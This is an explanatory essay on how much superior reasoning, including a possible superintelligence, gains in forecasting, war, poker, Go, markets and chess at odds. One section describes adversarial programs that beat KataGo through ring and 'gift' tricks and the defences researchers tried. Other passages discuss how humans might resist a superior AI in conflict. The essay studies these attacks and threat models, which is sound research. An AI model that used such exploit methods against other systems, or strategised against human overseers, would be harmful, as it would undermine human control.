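When AI systems on ForecastBench answer a market question, they see the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The superforecasters had such a price too. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared each entrant's forecasts with simply repeating that price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did reliably worse. None did reliably better, once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

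That allowance matters because some entrants will look good by luck. For 90 of them, the true edge over the price could plausibly have been zero. Chance alone would make about two of the 90 appear to beat the price, and two did: Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median forecast. Other people had singled out both entrants before Dominus ran the tests, so these results deserve more trust than those of two random winners, but they are far from conclusive.

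ForecastBench's own test models score 51.5 without the market price, barely above guessing, and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.93 they would get by copying the price. These models lack the research tools of the leading systems, so we can't infer from their scores how Cassi AI's system would do without the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group, finds that leading models add almost nothing to the price, and that two years of larger models haven't changed this. It also finds that superforecasters add much more, but this result rests on only one round of human forecasts.

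In strategic competition, this comparison can matter more than the one with people. Both sides can read newspapers and public prices, so a side gains an advantage over a well-informed opponent only by knowing more than those sources contain. Trading profits would be a stricter test of this, but no market prices the date of a secret offensive. Staff officers who have to estimate that date have no forecast to copy, and an AI that did well mainly by copying would lose most of its skill there.

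### A ceiling or a stage

A mediocre forecasting score may reflect how unpredictable events are, so scores alone can't show whether AI has reached a limit or is about to surpass people. The pattern of improvement over time is a little more informative.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute, put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of LLMs, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress. The institute extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026, give or take about a year. Parity seems to have come in July, so progress doesn't appear to have slowed as LLMs approached the human level. On Metaculus, the professionals' lead over the bots shrank by about one point between spring and summer, but that change is too small to distinguish from chance, and two seasons are too few to show whether the bots have stopped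 improving.

Dataset questions offer a better clue, since they have no prediction-market price to copy. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary table of these questions. If that ranking holds up, people had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy on them. But these questions reward looking up past figures and calculating how often things happen, so people may have lacked patience more than judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at political forecasting, but they allow for failings of this kind.

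de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI is not close to its ceiling because some of its faults should be fairly easy to fix. Bots can't read certain web pages, for instance. Other faults, such as misapplying probability, are more fundamental, but people have them too and de Neufville thinks AI can probably overcome them. The bots' main strength is the amount of research they do. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and in half an hour a bot can do work that would take de Neufville a week. Much of that is an advantage in time, which this kind of contest rewards but which doesn't show better reasoning.

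Forecasts therefore look likely to improve beyond parity on questions where research helps, but there is much less evidence that they can beat a market price that is already good.

Strategy also requires conditional forecasts, which tournaments seldom include. A government considering a blockade wants to know how likely war is with and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind superforecasters.

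Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments usually impose blockades when relations are already bad, so war may follow blockades more often even if blockades don't cause it. To test whether AI can tell cause from coincidence, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. Nobody can do that with real history, so an AI could become very good at predicting events without having been tested on comparing its own options.

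### Forecasting conflicts and new ventures

Violence tends to continue where it is already happening, so a model that predicts that next month's deaths will equal this month's can score well without foreseeing any change. The ViEWS project, a conflict forecasting system led from Uppsala University, held a competition to forecast changes in violence instead. *United they stand* (Vesco and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition, in which teams forecast the rise and fall of fighting across Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. A combination of the entries did better than the average entry, so the teams had noticed different patterns.

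Predicting the start of a war in a peaceful country is even harder, because such outbreaks are rare and the usual warning sign, recent violence, is missing. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) uses more than four million newspaper articles to look for other signs. A model that mostly predicts where existing wars will continue is not much help to a general worried about a surprise attack.

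Good averages can hide this weakness. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Matching the average also doesn't require much foresight, since someone who knows that 5% of crises lead to war can forecast 5% every time and be right on average without being able to tell which ones will.

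Business forecasts can often be checked sooner. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. Twenty language models compared every pair of projects, as did 346 managers as a group, while three investors with MBAs ranked the whole list. Everyone had the same information, so the test comes close to isolating a reasoning advantage.

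The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 and put about 60% of pairs in the right order. Combining that investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67. Accuracy rose more clearly with models' scores on a test of expert reasoning than with their scores on tests of factual knowledge or programming.

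Some of the advantage disappears if the aim is to pick the biggest winners. Five of the 30 projects raised nearly 90% of all the money. The managers' top five choices raised 85% as much as those five, about the same as the leading models' choices, while the best-ranked investor's choices raised only 50% as much. The managers had ranked the weak projects badly, but that would matter to few investors.

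The sample was also small, and picking the best of 20 models afterwards overstates the winner's skill. A second test on 26 other projects found slightly lower correlations, with Gemini still among the strongest. The larger limitation for strategy is that nobody in the test was trying to defeat the forecaster. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out competition among several actors.

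### What a hundred wars can teach

A forecaster can learn from a great many past Kickstarter projects, but a strategist who studies wars has far fewer cases.

Suppose an analyst begins with 1,000 equally plausible theories about what decides wars. One bit of evidence halves the number of theories still in contention, so singling out one takes about ten bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. How much evidence one war supplies depends on how sharply the theories disagree about it. If the true theory names the winner with probability p, while its rivals do no better than a coin toss, each war supplies on average

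bits per war = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When p is 0.68, this is about a tenth of a bit, so the analyst needs about 100 wars. The Correlates of War project, a standard source, lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, and soldiers fought the earliest of them with muskets. If luck plays a larger part, so that even the true theory is right only 55% of the time, the analyst needs nearly 1,400.

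A better reasoner can reduce the number of wars it needs in two ways. It can learn more from each war than who won, by studying losses, supplies and timing. It can also rule out theories using evidence from elsewhere, such as engineering or psychology. If that left only 30 plausible theories, about five bits would be enough to distinguish between them, or roughly 50 wars at a tenth of a bit each.

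Battles in the same war provide less evidence than the same number of independent battles would, because they involve the same armies, leaders and weapons. If the results of 100 battles have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they are only about as useful for estimating an average as nine independent battles. Historians have a similar problem whenever they draw general lessons from one well-documented war.

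Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that a superior mind would need much less evidence than people do. In the story, beings who run our universe as a simulation send a signal by making the stars flicker in a pattern. A humanity far cleverer than ours works out a great deal about the beings' world from very little data and eventually outwits them. Yudkowsky claims that an ideal reasoner would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple.

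The essay is a good warning against assuming that human learning is near the limit, but it can't show how much information the record of past wars contains. People certainly waste evidence, and AI weather models have shown that a better method can need much less data. But a video frame contains many thousands of bits, and apples fall the same way every time. Considering a theory is also much easier than confirming it, and the beings in the story were not trying to mislead anyone.

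AI progress is a recent example of forecasting without close precedents. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. One surprise is weak evidence, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Knowing the field, or having inside information, apparently helped more than general forecasting skill. But the leaders also had a commercial reason for optimism, and would have looked just as confident if progress had stalled.

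### Missing and falsified data

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that war is a poor setting for machine learning even when the algorithms are excellent. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means deciding what to aim for and which risks are worth taking. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. A company often has both, since it can collect data on millions of similar transactions and knows it wants profit, but an army may have neither. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect opponents to attack each other's data and judgement, so they foresee uncertainty and friction instead of quick robotic victories.

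The argument about data applies to any reasoner, however clever. The argument about judgement applies less to a superintelligence, which might be good at judgement too. It also applies less when a government has a clear and simple aim, such as sinking a particular ship.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, gives examples of how missing data can mislead forecasters in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026). One is from 1962, when the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger. CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, partly because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on history would tend to make the same mistake.

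But the CIA's director, John McCone, did suspect nuclear missiles that summer. He reasoned that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send so many anti-aircraft missiles to Cuba unless it had something valuable to protect. McCone drew a better conclusion than his analysts from the same reports, so the case shows the value of reasoning as well as the danger of missing data. He couldn't prove his suspicion, though, until a U-2 photographed the missiles.

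In 1973 Israel had ample evidence that Egypt was about to attack across the Suez Canal, but its head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt wouldn't dare. Brenner says AI can't cure closed minds. That is true when people ignore an AI adviser, but it doesn't apply to an AI that makes the decisions itself. Egypt had also held repeated exercises near the canal, and Israel had already mobilised once that year for an attack that never came. The record of these false alarms was accurate, but it wrongly suggested that the next warning would be false too. A system that learned from that record would have made the same mistake unless it considered why Egypt was producing it.

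A related difficulty is Handel's paradox, in which an attack may look so risky that the defender stops guarding against it, making it much less risky. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2026) cites American officers who in 1941 refused to wargame an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. A good reasoner can partly escape the paradox by guarding unlikely targets at random some of the time, as in an equilibrium strategy. Brenner accepts that AI will improve strategic planning and short-term political forecasting, but expects surprises to continue.

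False data reduces how much a reader can learn from a source. Suppose each of a source's reports answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and the reader can't tell which reports are false. If 10% are false, a report supplies 0.53 bits of information instead of one. If 30% are false, it supplies 0.12 bits, and if half are false, it supplies nothing, however intelligent the reader is.

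Reasoning becomes useful again when there are several sources. If three independent sources are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 22% of the time. A deceiver will therefore try to plant the same lie in all of them, and must keep troop movements, radio traffic and fuel deliveries consistent with it. A better reasoner is more likely to notice inconsistencies, but a deceiver who reasons better is also more likely to avoid them.

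### Choosing what to find out

Besides using whatever evidence arrives, a commander can send out scouts, and choosing where to send them is part of reasoning well.

Medicine offers a good test of this skill. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which its system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Generalists would normally send the very hard cases to a specialist, so the first gap overstates what the AI would add in a hospital, but this objection applies less to the second gap.

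A shortage of data hurts a reasoner who can ask good questions much less than one who can only read old records. A test whose two results are equally likely provides one bit of information, so ten such tests could in principle identify one disease among 1,000. A test for a single disease that the patient has a 1% chance of having provides only 0.08 bits on average. A reasoner who chooses good questions can therefore learn about twelve times as much from each one.

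This advantage is smaller against an enemy than against a disease. Doctors have seen pneumonia in millions of patients, and it looks the same on an X-ray whether or not it has been in the news. An enemy can hide from a reconnaissance flight, put out dummy tanks for it to photograph, or learn from its route what the other side is worried about. Surveillance can also change what the enemy does, since a government that discovers it is being closely watched may attack sooner or call off the attack.

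The best questions in war are therefore often about things that are hard to fake. In January 2022, American officials paid close attention to reports that Russia was moving blood supplies towards Ukraine. Tanks on a border may be a bluff, but blood spoils within weeks, and an army needs it only if it expects casualties. But once an army knows that its opponent is tracking blood supplies, it can move some as a bluff, and analysts have to find another sign.

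## What skill can win against an adapting opponent and against luck

An army can move some of its blood supplies at random so that an enemy tracking them learns little about its plans. Game theory gives an exact limit on how much even a perfect reasoner can gain against an opponent who randomises well.

### What an opponent can guarantee

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It covers contests between two players who each have a finite number of strategies and in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the first player chooses strategies with probabilities x, the second with probabilities y, and the table A gives the first player's winnings for each pair of choices. Then

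max over x of (min over y of xAy) = min over y of (max over x of xAy) = v

For some number v, the first player can randomise so as to win at least v on average whatever the second player does, and the second player can randomise so as to concede no more than v on average. If the second player does this, the first player cannot average more than v, however intelligent they are.

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, rock earns

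(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = 0

Paper and scissors also earn 0, and so does any mixture of the three, so even a superintelligence can only break even.

Randomising evenly is safe, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, whom a more observant player would beat every time. Suppose an opponent plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per round, which is the opponent's exploitability. But a player who always chooses paper can lose a full point per round once the opponent notices. It also takes about 200 rounds to be fairly sure that the extra rocks are a habit and not luck, and by then the habit may have changed, perhaps chaotically, as in Galla and Farmer's simulations.

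In other games, a mistake loses points even if the opponent doesn't notice it. Some children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors because both fall in, and loses to paper, which covers it. An equilibrium strategy here is to play paper, scissors and well a third of the time each, and never rock. Rock beats only one of those three moves, so an opponent who plays it loses a third of a point per round on average, even if the equilibrium player isn't paying attention. Poker is more like this version, and war probably is too, since both offer plenty of moves that are bad against any sensible opponent.

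If the two sides start level, v is zero, and the better reasoner gains only from the other side's errors. Those gains may still be large, because the theorem shows that a safe strategy exists but doesn't supply one. Finding one in a large contest is hard, and the better reasoner is likely to get closer.

The guarantee also disappears when there are more than two players. If three people divide a prize by majority vote, any two can split it and leave the third with nothing, however well the third reasons. Similarly, a country facing a coalition can't protect itself by randomising.

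### How much good players give away

Poker offers the best measurements of these errors because researchers have programs that play close to equilibrium. In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for a simple two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it (the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any cards).

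No-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, is far more complicated. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists in the two-player game and won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. A player who folds every hand loses 75 big blinds per hundred, about five times what the specialists lost.

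Libratus aimed for equilibrium and profited when its opponents strayed from it, mostly without studying their weaknesses. The professionals looked for weaknesses in Libratus, and each night the program worked out better answers to the bets they had been using most. An opponent that tried to exploit the professionals directly might have won more, at the risk of becoming easier to exploit itself, so 14.7 probably underestimates how much they could lose.

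The match had to be long because luck affects the result of a single hand far more than skill does. In this form of poker, chance typically moves the result of a hand by about 15 big blinds, so an average gain of 0.147 big blinds per hand takes roughly 10,000 hands to equal the typical effect of chance on the total. After 120,000 hands, the expected lead is more than three times the typical effect of chance over that many hands.

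In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. It won about 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, after a correction for luck. Equilibrium play guarantees nothing at a table of six, but Pluribus showed that a similar approach can still work there in practice. Governments, unlike poker players, can openly form alliances, so this result may not carry over to them.

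A winning record doesn't show that a player is hard to exploit. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several leading no-limit programs from the years before Libratus against a simple program designed to find their errors. The leading programs lost more than if they had folded every hand. They had done well against each other because none of them searched for those errors.

Researchers have since approached equilibrium in much larger games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) cites a method that scaled to Stratego, a board game in which two armies fight with pieces whose ranks are hidden. Stratego's tree of possible games is 10^175 times as large as Go's. Still, the game has fixed rules and moves, and a general can't list all of an enemy's options in the same way.

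### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise. KataGo, the strongest Go program whose code is public, plays far better than any human in ordinary games, but it turned out to be highly exploitable.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. Their best-known attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. Human experts have learned this method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

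The attacker trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from them. It couldn't inspect the copy's internal workings, but it could look up how KataGo would respond in any position. Together, these conditions gave the attacker a large information advantage.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo could be made safe from attack. The table gives the results for newly trained attackers. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for its standard versions to play at a superhuman level.

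| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice against known attacks (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice against known attacks (December 2023 version) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice against known attacks (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
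| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer built the first defence by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker then stopped winning, but retrained attackers won with variations of the attack. One exploited a different flaw by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones as if it could recapture, although a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal.

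For the second defence, the researchers trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this nine times. The third defence tested a suggestion that KataGo made mistakes around large rings because its neural network judged the safety of stones from nearby patterns. The researchers replaced the network with a vision transformer, which relies less on local patterns, but the new program had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent who tries this kind of attack.

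Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, often needing only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender. The attacker behind the "gift" used 6% as much. But they also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to beat them, and with even a little search, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had already met. It lost to whichever attacker was trained after KataGo's own training stopped. An army that fixes its AI system before a war, and whose enemy obtains a copy, would be in a similar position. An army that could retrain its system between battles would be much harder to exploit.

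More search also helps KataGo. The summary *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. Sixteen times as much search removed more than half of the losses. Even then, a program far better than any human still lost more than a quarter of its games against the attacker to a trick that a novice can learn to avoid.

This is only limited comfort to people hoping to resist a superintelligence. They couldn't practise thousands of times against a frozen copy of it unless its developers let them, and it might notice a trick after the first loss. But people can find some weaknesses without a copy, as Go players did when they discovered new versions of the ring by playing online. Once somebody publishes a trick, others can use it without repeating the search.

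The problem apparently persists. The Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The human makes messy, senseless-looking moves, and the program follows along until its position collapses. Ke said this works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. His claim is an opinion, not a controlled test, but it fits the results of Tseng and colleagues.

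### Why nothing beats everything

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so which player is best depends on the opponent.

Elo ratings cannot represent cycles. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games and ends up with the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every pairing, when the actual chances are 90% and 10%. A measure of general reasoning ability could mislead in the same way about who would win a particular war.

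*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) gives an example of a cycle from computer chess. In a 2021 ranking, the engine Stockfish had the better record against Fat Fritz, Fat Fritz against Houdini, and Houdini against Stockfish. Strong engines draw most of their games, so chance could have produced this cycle. The KataGo example is much clearer because its win rates are so lopsided.

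They also prove that in some contests no learner can defeat every possible opponent. The proof covers games in which every strategy loses to at least one other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Two learning programs receive each other's code, and each then produces a program to play the game. Suppose one learner, W, could defeat all others. A rival could run W's code to see which playing program W will produce, then produce one that beats it, so W would lose to that rival.

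This is consistent with the minimax theorem. W fails because its rival knows exactly what it will do. If W picks its strategy at random in the right proportions, the rival can predict only the proportions. W then does no worse than v on average, though it can't win every time.

How much the proof limits a superintelligence depends on who can predict whom. The proof requires a rival that can simulate W completely, and no human government could simulate a mind much more capable than those of its leaders. Klimenko and Klimenko point out that if only one side can see the other's plans, it has a very large advantage in these games. A superintelligence that could predict human leaders, while they couldn't predict it, would therefore gain more from a cyclic contest than from one with a single best strategy. The leaders could again protect themselves best by making some of their choices at random.

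A second proof by Klimenko and Klimenko extends the result to games that do have a best strategy. A player who would lose with any move can refuse to finish, as long as nobody can prove that it will never finish. They suggest that weaker sides may stall in a similar way in the real world. Chess prevents this with a clock, but a weak army can often put off the decisive battle for years.

### How many matches a small edge needs

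Luck can hide a real advantage for a long time, even against an opponent who never adapts. A poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent wins only 53.3% of matches, so Duersch and colleagues estimate that the better player needs 105 matches to have a 75% chance of being ahead.

That number follows from a simple rule. After n matches, the share that a player has won typically differs from its long-run value by about 0.5/√n. For a 75% chance of being ahead, the player's edge must be about 0.67 times this amount, which gives

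matches needed ≈ 0.114/(p − 0.5)²

where p is the chance of winning each match. Halving the edge quadruples the number of matches. A 75% chance isn't very demanding either. To be ahead with 95% probability, the same poker player needs about 620 matches.

Each match in these data is a whole two-player tournament that lasts until one player has all the chips, so it involves many decisions. In simulations that Duersch and colleagues cite, a player from the top 1% needed about 1,500 hands to have a 75% chance of beating one from the bottom 1%.

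The figure of about 100 matches also depends on which players are counted. The published study covers people who had played at least 25 matches. In a 2017 version, Duersch and colleagues got 59 matches for people who had played at least 100, and 1,405 for everyone. The figure for everyone makes poker look more random than it is, because all players start with the same rating and at least half of them had entered just one match, so their ratings had hardly had time to spread out. The figure for frequent players is a better guide to contests between experienced opponents.

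Skill seems to matter less when the stakes are higher. In a follow-up study of online poker, Lambrecht found that players' ratings are closer together in games for more money and in faster formats. This is probably because expensive games attract good players, who differ less from each other than beginners do, and faster formats leave less time to play well. Luck might likewise decide more of the contests between two great powers with capable staffs and similar AI systems than between two less competent governments. A superintelligence facing human generals would be a different case, since the difference in skill could be enormous.

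### A few large battles or many small ones

In poker tournaments and wars, a run of bad luck can eliminate the better player before the advantage has had time to show. Mathematicians call this problem the gambler's ruin. Two sides hold N units of resources between them. In each round one unit passes from the loser to the winner, and they continue until one side has everything. A side that starts with i units and wins each round with probability p, and loses with probability q = 1 − p, takes everything with probability

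P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

If each side is equally likely to win a round, the formula reduces to i/N, so a side that starts with a tenth of the total resources wins the contest a tenth of the time.

With better judgement, that side might win 52% of rounds. If each round stakes a hundredth of the total, it starts with 10 units out of 100, q/p is 0.923, and P is (1 − 0.449)/(1 − 0.0003), or 55%, so a small advantage in skill outweighs a ninefold advantage in resources. But if each round stakes a tenth of the total, the same side starts with 1 unit out of 10 and has a 48% chance of losing everything in the first round. P is then only (1 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.449), or 14%.

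| Chance of winning each round | Each round stakes a tenth of the total | Each round stakes a hundredth | Each round stakes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 14% | 55% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 21% | 87% | Over 99.99% |
| 60% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.99% |

With large stakes, the smaller side would have to win two rounds in three to have an even chance overall. Its advantage also takes more rounds to have an effect when the stakes are small. If it has a 52% chance of winning each round, the contest lasts about 1,130 rounds on average when each round is for a hundredth of the total, but only about 10 when each is for a tenth.

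Few wars contain a thousand separate decisions of similar importance. Many are decided by a handful of choices, such as whether to attack, where to land and when to ask for terms. A slight advantage in reasoning does little to protect the poorer side in such a war, though it could be decisive in a long war if it applied to every skirmish, shipment and repair. This is a reason to expect superior reasoning to matter more in cyber conflict or commerce, where decisions are numerous and most are small.

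The two sides benefit from rounds of different sizes. A better reasoner with fewer resources should avoid large battles, and the richer opponent should force them, for instance by attacking something the poorer side can't afford to lose. If the better reasoner is also richer, it should prefer many small rounds, and its opponent's best hope is to gamble on a large one. Superior reasoning includes recognising this and arranging the contest accordingly, but the opponent usually has some influence over the size of the rounds too.

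The formula leaves out several features of war. It keeps the chance of winning a round fixed, but an army that has lost most of its tanks usually fights worse, which hurts the side that starts with less. It also treats the rounds as independent, although a single error, such as misjudging the enemy's willingness to fight, can lose many battles. Other omissions favour the better reasoner, which may learn during the war and win more of the later rounds, and can decline rounds with poor odds.

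### Markets

Investors can choose the size of their stakes more freely than generals can, but even an investor who knows more than the market can lose money by staking too much. A bettor who wins 52% of even-money bets does best in the long run by staking 4% of the remaining money on each, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. The money then typically doubles in about 870 bets. If the same bettor stakes 20% each time, half the money will typically be gone after 56 bets, even though every bet was in the bettor's favour.

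One investor can beat the stock market only if others do worse than it, because all investors together earn the market's return before costs. As in poker, superior reasoning therefore profits from other people's mistakes, but professional investors have removed most of the obvious ones. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French studied American mutual funds over more than two decades and concluded in 2010 that few managers had enough skill to cover their costs.

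Some founders of AI forecasting companies say they do much better. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. These anecdotes are hard to interpret because both founders have something to sell, and founders who lost money have little reason to tell a journalist.

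The gambler's ruin formula gives a rough estimate of how likely the first story would be by luck alone. In a series of fair bets, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million before going broke is at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. If 100,000 people with no skill had tried it, one or two might have succeeded. Far fewer than 100,000 people run AI forecasting companies, so if the story is accurate, skill is the more likely explanation. The second claim is less surprising on its own. If it refers to one year, and chance typically moves such a fund's results by 15 percentage points, about one in twenty unskilled funds would do as well. The company also reported similar success on two prediction markets, which would be harder to explain by luck if outsiders confirmed it.

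There is a little public evidence. A bot from Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi story, beat every human in a finance forecasting tournament. In the Metaculus Cup, where luck plays a large part, a Preseen bot came third in spring, but a Preseen bot was in 40th place partway through the summer.

Speed and diligence may explain much of the profit. Astral Codex Ten notes that a person might need several hours to find a mispriced bet and several more to analyse it, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. If the bets are independent, a bettor who wins 53.3% of them and places 200 a week would pass the 620 bets needed for a fairly reliable lead in just over three weeks. An AI might therefore earn far more than a good human trader without reasoning any better about a single bet.

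The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat, which would have meant turning $2 million into more than $100 billion. He said Kalshi held a limited amount of easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar AIs had also begun competing with him for what was left.

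## How large a material handicap superior play can overcome

Chess at odds, where the stronger player starts without a piece or two, is a fairly clean test of how much material greater skill can make up for, because nothing else about the game changes.

The blogger titotal played Stockfish this way in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549 and titotal about 1100, the level of a casual player who knows the basics. With equal pieces, titotal would be expected to win about one in 1.3 million games under the Elo formula. Chess players count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

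| Stockfish starts without | Points | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 | Lost every game |
| A rook | 5 | About 20 losses before the first draw, then about 30 more games before the first win |
| Two bishops | 6 | Two wins and two losses |
| The queen | 9 | One loss in ten games |

With an extra queen, titotal needed only to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. Trading increases the relative lead. At the start, the player with the extra queen has 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% lead. Once the knights and bishops are gone, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish has few pieces left for setting traps.

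An extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops did, though it is worth only one point less. A rook usually stays in its corner until the board clears, so titotal was in effect playing the opening with equal pieces, and had usually lost most of the lead before the rook came into play.

Material is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight makes up for a rating deficit of about 1,000 Elo points for an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

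titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight hardly matter. The games show that they do, because an amateur with an extra queen can beat something far stronger than a grandmaster. titotal admits that they don't show what would count as a queen in a conflict with AI.

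### Playing for mistakes

Stockfish is a poor choice for this experiment because it picks its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. When it starts a queen down, it evaluates every line as lost and tends to choose the one that loses most slowly. A strong human in that position tries to make the opponent's decisions difficult. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that at odds, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means giving up a couple more pawns.

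Volunteers have built versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that play this way. A commenter on the forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says the volunteers trained these versions against Maia, a set of neural networks that imitate human players. The programs could therefore learn which positions people tend to misplay.

Early versions of the program played better as they examined more positions, but only up to a point, after which they got worse and began to play like an ordinary engine. A deep search finds the reply that refutes a trap, even when hardly any human would see it. The program wrongly assumed that its opponent would play that reply, so it gave up its best chances. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a remedy in which the program keeps improving its own moves but, after a set amount of search, stops improving the replies it expects. This added about 150 Elo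 points against people online.

In November 2025, 19 strong players met at a Jerusalem chess club to play these programs for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results of the 31 games in which the program started without a rook. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's, and it performed like a player rated 2321. It ran on one home computer, played up to 12 games at once and moved within seconds, while its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Most of them were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often better than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low.

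The human winners had to play almost perfectly. They all scored at least 97% on a standard measure of accuracy, which compares a player's moves with an engine's choices, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. Complexity helped the program, which was the better reasoner. It kept the position so complicated that the losing players eventually missed something. The winners found ways to simplify.

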